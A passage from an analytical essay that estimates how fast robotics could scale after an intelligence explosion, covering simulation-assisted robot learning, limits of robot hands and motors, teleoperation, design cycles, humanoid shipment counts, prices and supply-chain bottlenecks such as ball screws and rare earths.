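More attempts give more chances to succeed by luck, so Li and colleagues also tested whether Astra used what it had learned. On six tasks with a new arrangement of objects each round, it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts in rounds four to six. When they withheld all information from earlier rounds, it succeeded in 3 of 36. The attempts come from only 12 series, so they aren't independent, but the difference is large. Some of the lessons also remained useful without further revision. When Li and colleagues stopped all revision and tried the saved folders on new arrangements, Astra succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts.

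The most important information was the verdict on each attempt. Astra succeeded 5 times in 36 without the verdicts and reasons for failure, even though it kept its notes and past images. With just the folder and the verdicts, it succeeded 17 times. These verdicts are exact in simulation, but an automatic judge on hardware would sometimes be wrong, as Navasardyan and colleagues found, so the gains might be much smaller.

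These results show that gains can carry over between rounds, but they don't show recursion. The systems improved the notes and tools they used for the tasks, and nobody tested whether the systems had become better at making such improvements.

If such a loop ran on a real robot under the same time limits, 17 rounds would take less than 15 minutes of motion, because each attempt involved at most 52 seconds of movement. The GPT systems were allowed up to 70 minutes of reasoning and 30 minutes of revision per round, or about 28 hours in all. The robot would be idle for most of that time, as the robots in *ENPIRE* often were.

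### How much physical work remains

To estimate the combined effect, take the earlier example of a lab that compares fifty variants of a learning procedure, with 300 practice attempts each, and then confirms that the best one improves on the old version. Suppose simulation can narrow the fifty variants to five, and better learning cuts practice to 30 attempts. Both figures are assumptions. With one robot and one minute per attempt, the physical work would take:

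| | Confirming a gain from 50% to 90% | Confirming a gain from 99% to 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All practice on the robot | 10.4 days | 16.9 days |
| Simulation leaves five variants | 26 hours | 7.6 days |
| Each variant also needs a tenth of the practice | 3 hours | 6.6 days |

Physical practice falls by 99% in both columns. This makes the whole process about 80 times as fast for the large gain. For the small gain, it is only about 2.6 times as fast because the robot still has to complete 9,400 test trials. These methods therefore help most while a robot is far from reliable. The estimate leaves out the physical data needed to build the simulator or world model, such as the 30 hours of play in *PlayWorld*, but a lab can reuse that data.

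A good enough simulator could shorten the final test too. If engineers recreate each real trial in simulation and also run many extra simulated trials, the number of real trials they need falls to

n × (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number needed without simulation and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, trial by trial. With a correlation of 0.9, the 9,400 trials would fall to about 1,800. With 0.5, they would fall only to about 7,000. The 0.88 that Yin and colleagues measured doesn't settle which is realistic, because it compares the average success rates of whole policies. To help with a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, a simulator would have to predict which particular attempts fail.

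Some physical testing remains necessary even with an excellent simulator. Training rewards a policy for any movement that scores well, including movements that succeed only because the simulated physics is wrong. Picking the best of fifty variants makes it more likely that the winner benefited from such an error, and running more tests in the same simulator would repeat it. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers also have to test whether a simulation is good enough to reject bad revisions. One way is to run a few of the rejected variants on the robot along with the highest-scoring ones, which adds some trials but shows whether the simulator is discarding good variants.

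## Whether hands, motors and factories are the limiting part

Software that could control any robot would still have to work with the robots that exist. If their hands are too weak for a job or can't sense touch well enough, engineers have to invent, test and manufacture a better hand before even a perfect controller can do that job. If the hands are already good enough, the remaining delay is the time it takes to build more robots.

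Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues in detail that the hardware falls short. The essay is undated but probably comes from late 2024 or 2025, since it treats Google DeepMind's Genie 2 as a current world model. It concludes that even with perfectly realistic simulation and the best possible learning algorithm, today's robots could do some useful jobs but not everything people do.

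### What hands and motors lack

An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. The essay, drawing on an article in Construction Physics, says the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, which its maker promotes as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can lift 4. The difference in touch is larger. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the essay cites one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94.

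Some of these figures look dated. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from a German institute that studies China, describes a factory robot from Kepler Robotics that carries up to 30 kilograms. That is the load for the whole robot, so it doesn't show how hard the fingers can grip. The report is closer to the essay on fine work, saying that Chinese humanoids still struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts.

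The number of sensors in a hand is only a rough guide to what it can do. Robot arms with nothing close to human touch have learned to insert pins and USB plugs reliably after an hour or two of practice, although each arm practised one narrow task at a fixed station. The humanoids' trouble with similar jobs may therefore come partly from their control software, and better AI could fix that part without a new hand.

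Motors are a more basic problem, because they produce less torque for their weight as they shrink. A motor's torque comes from current flowing through wire in a magnetic field. If every dimension halves and the current per square millimetre of wire stays the same, the torque falls to a sixteenth but the weight falls only to an eighth. Small motors cool more easily, so their wire can carry more current, which recovers some of the loss. Even so, a motor that fits inside a finger is weak for its weight, and when it holds a grip without moving, all the power it draws turns into heat.

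Engineers usually compensate for a motor's low torque with a gearbox. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the torque by almost 100, but it also multiplies the motor's effective inertia at the joint by 10,000. This makes a robot finger slow to react, and friction in the gears makes it harder to sense a light contact through the motor.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is paying for several ways around this. One group is layering electrodes with liquid droplets to make an artificial muscle for finger joints. Another has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle, but so far only at very high voltage. Other projects would replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets, or use clutches to share one gearbox among several joints. One team working on touch has a material whose conductivity changes with the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature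 sensors in an artificial skin.

AI could propose materials for all of these projects and model how they behave. Inference Magazine argues that AI couldn't finish the work alone, because the models need experimental data and a simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use. Very capable AI would reduce the number of rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them. This argument seems right for new materials, but it matters much less if the motors and sensors already on sale are good enough for most jobs.

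### What people can do through a robot

One commenter on the essay thought hands, motors and factories might be the limiting part. People learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and the commenter recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of such a robot folding sheets and clearing a table. The commenter argued that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should be better at this than people, so it could skip years of research on robot learning and steer the robots itself.

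The argument is that a robot's body must be capable of anything a person can do by steering it, and may be capable of more. MERICS warns that many impressive videos of humanoids show remote-controlled or preprogrammed machines, which is a good reason to doubt the software. Remote-controlled demonstrations are still useful evidence about the hardware, although viewers can rarely tell from a video how many attempts it took.

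In the phone-packing study with 96 robots, the trained policy eventually performed much better than people steering the same type of robot by remote control. The hardware could therefore do much more than its human operators were able to achieve with it. This was one task with light, rigid objects, so the result is weak evidence about how robots would perform at wiring a cabinet or fitting a heavy gearbox.

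Evidence about speed is weaker. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. They mostly did limited jobs such as sorting parts and checking quality. We can't tell from this estimate how much of the gap is due to slow software and how much to slow hardware.

There is also an economic reason for caution. If a remote operator works at half the speed of a local worker for a quarter of the wage, the labour costs half as much per item, before paying for the robot. If today's robots could do most manual work at that speed under remote control, companies would have a strong incentive to staff factories in rich countries with remote operators in poor ones.

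Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) predicts that remote control will lead to the first truly commercial uses of humanoids, in dangerous work and where wages differ greatly between regions. These uses are still only predicted, which suggests that remote-controlled robots are too slow, too fragile or too expensive for most jobs. But the market is very young, so this evidence isn't strong.

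A superhuman controller would avoid some of the operators' problems. It could read every sensor directly and correct a slip within milliseconds, whereas a person watching a screen usually can't feel what the robot is touching. But it couldn't recover information that the sensors never collected, or lift 20 kilograms with a hand that can hold only 4.

A fairly cheap experiment could show how much the hands matter. To gather training data, researchers already have people perform tasks with handheld robot grippers. They could give people a long list of factory and household jobs to do twice, once with bare hands and once with the gripper. Jobs that people can do only with bare hands need a better robot hand, however good the AI is. For the rest, the gripper is probably adequate, though the robot's arm and motors might still be too slow.

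The whole list matters more for robots that build robots than for robots that help people, because any job left to people eventually limits production. So the remote-operation reply gives good reason to expect that today's robots could do much more, but it doesn't show that they could run an economy alone.

### One turn of the robot-design loop

Where a job does need a better body, the pace of improvement depends on how quickly a company can turn an idea into a production robot. The Chinese maker AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told Global Times that building a working laboratory prototype, designing a robot for mass production and setting up a supply chain are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

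Robot makers seldom publish how long each step takes, so the weeks below are guesses for a new humanoid. The exception is the durability test, which takes six weeks because it requires 1,000 hours of continuous running. The estimate assumes that engineers now need two rounds of prototypes and tests, and that with better AI they would need only one.

| Step | Weeks now | Weeks with much better AI | What takes the remaining time |
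|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 16 | 2 | Decisions, and data on new parts |
| Building prototypes | 12 (two rounds) | 4 (one round) | Machining, deliveries, assembly |
| Durability tests | 12 (two rounds) | 6 (one round) | Running the robot in real time |
| Tooling and suppliers | 12 | 8 | Making moulds and fixtures, approving parts |
| First production run | 12 | 8 | Finding and fixing faults on the line |
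| Total | 64 | 28 | |

In this example, AI cuts design time to an eighth but makes the whole turn only about 2.3 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the turn would still take 26 weeks. After the design stage, most of the time AI saves comes from avoiding the second prototype, which fits the essay's view that AI would reduce the number of rounds. To go much faster, a company would have to shorten the physical steps, perhaps by printing parts instead of moulding them or by testing them under heavier loads so they wear out sooner.

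There are some real figures for how long the last stage of the process takes. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that the Chinese company Galbot launched a wheeled, two-armed robot for heavy loads in January 2026 and announced in March that the robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL. That is fast, but the two months cover only installation and approval at one site, because the robot already existed at launch.

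Production of a settled design can also grow quickly. AgiBot delivered 5,168 robots in 2025, according to All About Industries, and 杨 reports a count of about 9,700 for the first half of 2026. Its yearly rate thus rose nearly fourfold. Assembling more humanoids has evidently been easier than designing one that can replace a factory worker.

### How many robots companies make

Another commenter on the Inference Magazine essay expected that when superintelligence arrives, there will be too few robots, and they won't be good enough, to build the first factories, so people would have to build them. The number of robots is easy to check in principle, but published counts disagree.

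The research firm Omdia counted 13,317 humanoids delivered in 2025, while Interact Analysis estimates that makers produced more than 20,000 that year, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three of them. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives IDC's figure, and China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives one from Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body.

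| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng | More than 40,000 from China |

The counts may differ partly because they use different definitions. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports Unitree's own total, which leaves out machines on wheels that other counts may include. The twofold difference matters less for long-run growth, where it amounts to a single doubling.

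Production has kept rising. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects over 50,000 for the full year.

The yearly figures add up to a world stock of between 50,000 and 60,000 humanoids, excluding the higher Chinese counts. If every one of them had a perfect controller and worked three shifts a day at human speed, they would do the work of at most 180,000 people. The true figure would be lower, because many of them are small models made for research and shows. By comparison, China alone has nearly 300 million migrant workers, according to MERICS.

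Industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts installations in 2025 at more than 600,000 and the number of robots in operation at 5 million. Better software could get more out of these machines, but most of them stand in one place, do one job, and can't move to another machine or pick up a screwdriver.

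### Whether anyone would buy more of them

For now, humanoid makers seem to lack useful work for their robots more than they lack factories. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications. The rest went mostly to research, data collection and entertainment. Most of the real-world projects were small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or business ties with the maker. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) also finds that mass production is running ahead of proven demand.

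The mix has shifted a little since then. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨, entertainment, education and data collection still took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but manufacturing reached 13% and warehouses 5%. Together, manufacturing and warehouses took about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 forecast for its industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. In the third quarter, however, most of the growth came from parks, shops and public places.

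Robots bought for data collection don't do factory work, but they can help train better policies. Some of the non-factory purchases that make industrial demand look weak today are therefore investments in the robot-learning loop. It is unclear how many, because the published shares combine data collection with education.

Price is the other obstacle. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission reports that UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, which brought in 41% of its 2 billion yuan in revenue. That averages about 760,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) per robot, which is above the MERICS range but may include software and services. Unitree's small G1 costs much less, at around €11,650.

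The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, which is two years of a worker's labour cost at 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that one robot replaces one worker. The price a factory could afford changes a great deal with the robot's speed and hours:

| Robot's speed compared with a worker | Affordable price, one shift | Affordable price, three shifts |
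|---|---|---|
| Half | 80,000 yuan | 240,000 yuan |
| Equal | 160,000 yuan | 480,000 yuan |
| Double | 320,000 yuan | 960,000 yuan |

At half a human worker's speed, even a robot that works three shifts isn't worth 300,000 yuan. At the same speed as a human, it would be worth almost the top of the average price range, with no change to the hardware. Better control software could therefore turn demand from weak to very strong fairly suddenly. The calculation ignores electricity, repairs and supervision, so the robot would actually be worth somewhat less.

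It also assumes that the robot lasts for two years of three shifts a day, or about 17,500 hours. Interact Analysis lists inadequate hardware endurance among the main technical obstacles. If a robot wears out after one year, the affordable price halves. Battery life is less of a problem. Live in the Future gives 90 minutes between charges, which would mean 16 battery changes a day. That is awkward, but a person or the robot itself can swap a battery much faster than it can be recharged.

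### From today's output to 10 million a year

If AI did make humanoids worth buying, factories could quickly become the limit. Ten million robots a year is a useful target for comparison, because at human speed and three shifts a day, each year's output would add the labour of 30 million people. The number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(10,000,000 / current yearly output)

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Year reached if output doubles yearly | Year reached if output doubles every two years |
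|---|---|---|---|
| 13,317 humanoids in 2025 (Omdia) | 9.6 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 20,000 humanoids in 2025 (Interact Analysis) | 9.0 | 2034 | 2043 |
| 50,000 humanoids in 2026 (Counterpoint forecast) | 7.6 | 2034 | 2041 |
| 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 | 4.1 | 2029 | 2033 |

Humanoid shipments are now growing faster than either column assumes. Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, or about two doublings in a year. At that pace, output would reach 10 million around 2030. But while output is very small, manufacturers can use parts and factories that already exist for other products. Many Chinese humanoids, for example, contain batteries and sensors from the electric-car industry. That spare supply won't last through the seven or eight doublings needed to reach 10 million.

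Forecasters expect slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which is close to doubling every year. Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Interact Analysis predicts just over 700,000 a year for real-world applications in 2035, with large-scale commercial use starting only after 2032. All three forecasts appear to assume ordinary progress in AI, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after an intelligence explosion.

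Industrial robots start much closer to the target but are growing more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rate that would double annual installations in about ten years. Chinese production is growing faster. 王 (2026) reports in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* that China's output of industrial robots rose 32.3% in the first ten months of 2026, and output would double in two and a half years if that growth continued.

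### Screws, magnets and hands

A robot maker can add assembly lines quickly and still run out of parts. Three companies, Schaeffler in Germany and THK and NSK in Japan, supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, with small balls rolling between the screw and its nut to cut friction. Making one requires very accurate grinding, so a new supplier needs more than the design to produce it.

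Suppose the screw makers have enough spare capacity to supply four times as many robots as are made today, and can then double their output every two years. If robot assembly doubles every year, it uses up the spare capacity in two years. After that, robot output also doubles every two years, even if the assembly lines could grow faster.

Hands may be scarce too. Li (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* that many humanoid makers are cutting prices and losing money, while profits are concentrated among suppliers of dexterous hands. The reason could be that good hands are harder to make than the rest of the robot, or only that hand suppliers have fewer competitors than humanoid makers, which now number about 150 in China.

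Robot makers depend on China for most other parts. MERICS finds that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components, including many kinds of actuator (the motor units that move the joints) and the rare earths for strong magnets. This helps companies such as Unitree sell at less than half the price of foreign competitors. China also installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about nine times as many as the United States.

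Chinese makers in turn depend on the American company Nvidia for the computers inside their robots and much of the training software. An industrial explosion in one country would therefore have to begin with imports, or wait while that country built the industries it lacks. A trade dispute could interrupt supplies to either side. China is probably in the better position because it already makes most of the parts and finished robots, but it would still have to replace Nvidia's chips and the German and Japanese screws.

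Engineers could also design around a scarce part. For example, some of the ARIA projects would reduce the number of gearboxes a robot needs, and a joint that rotates directly doesn't need a ball screw. But each change requires another pass through the robot-design loop, which took 28 weeks in the example above even with much better AI. Replacing gears with magnets would probably also increase demand for rare earths, most of which come from China.
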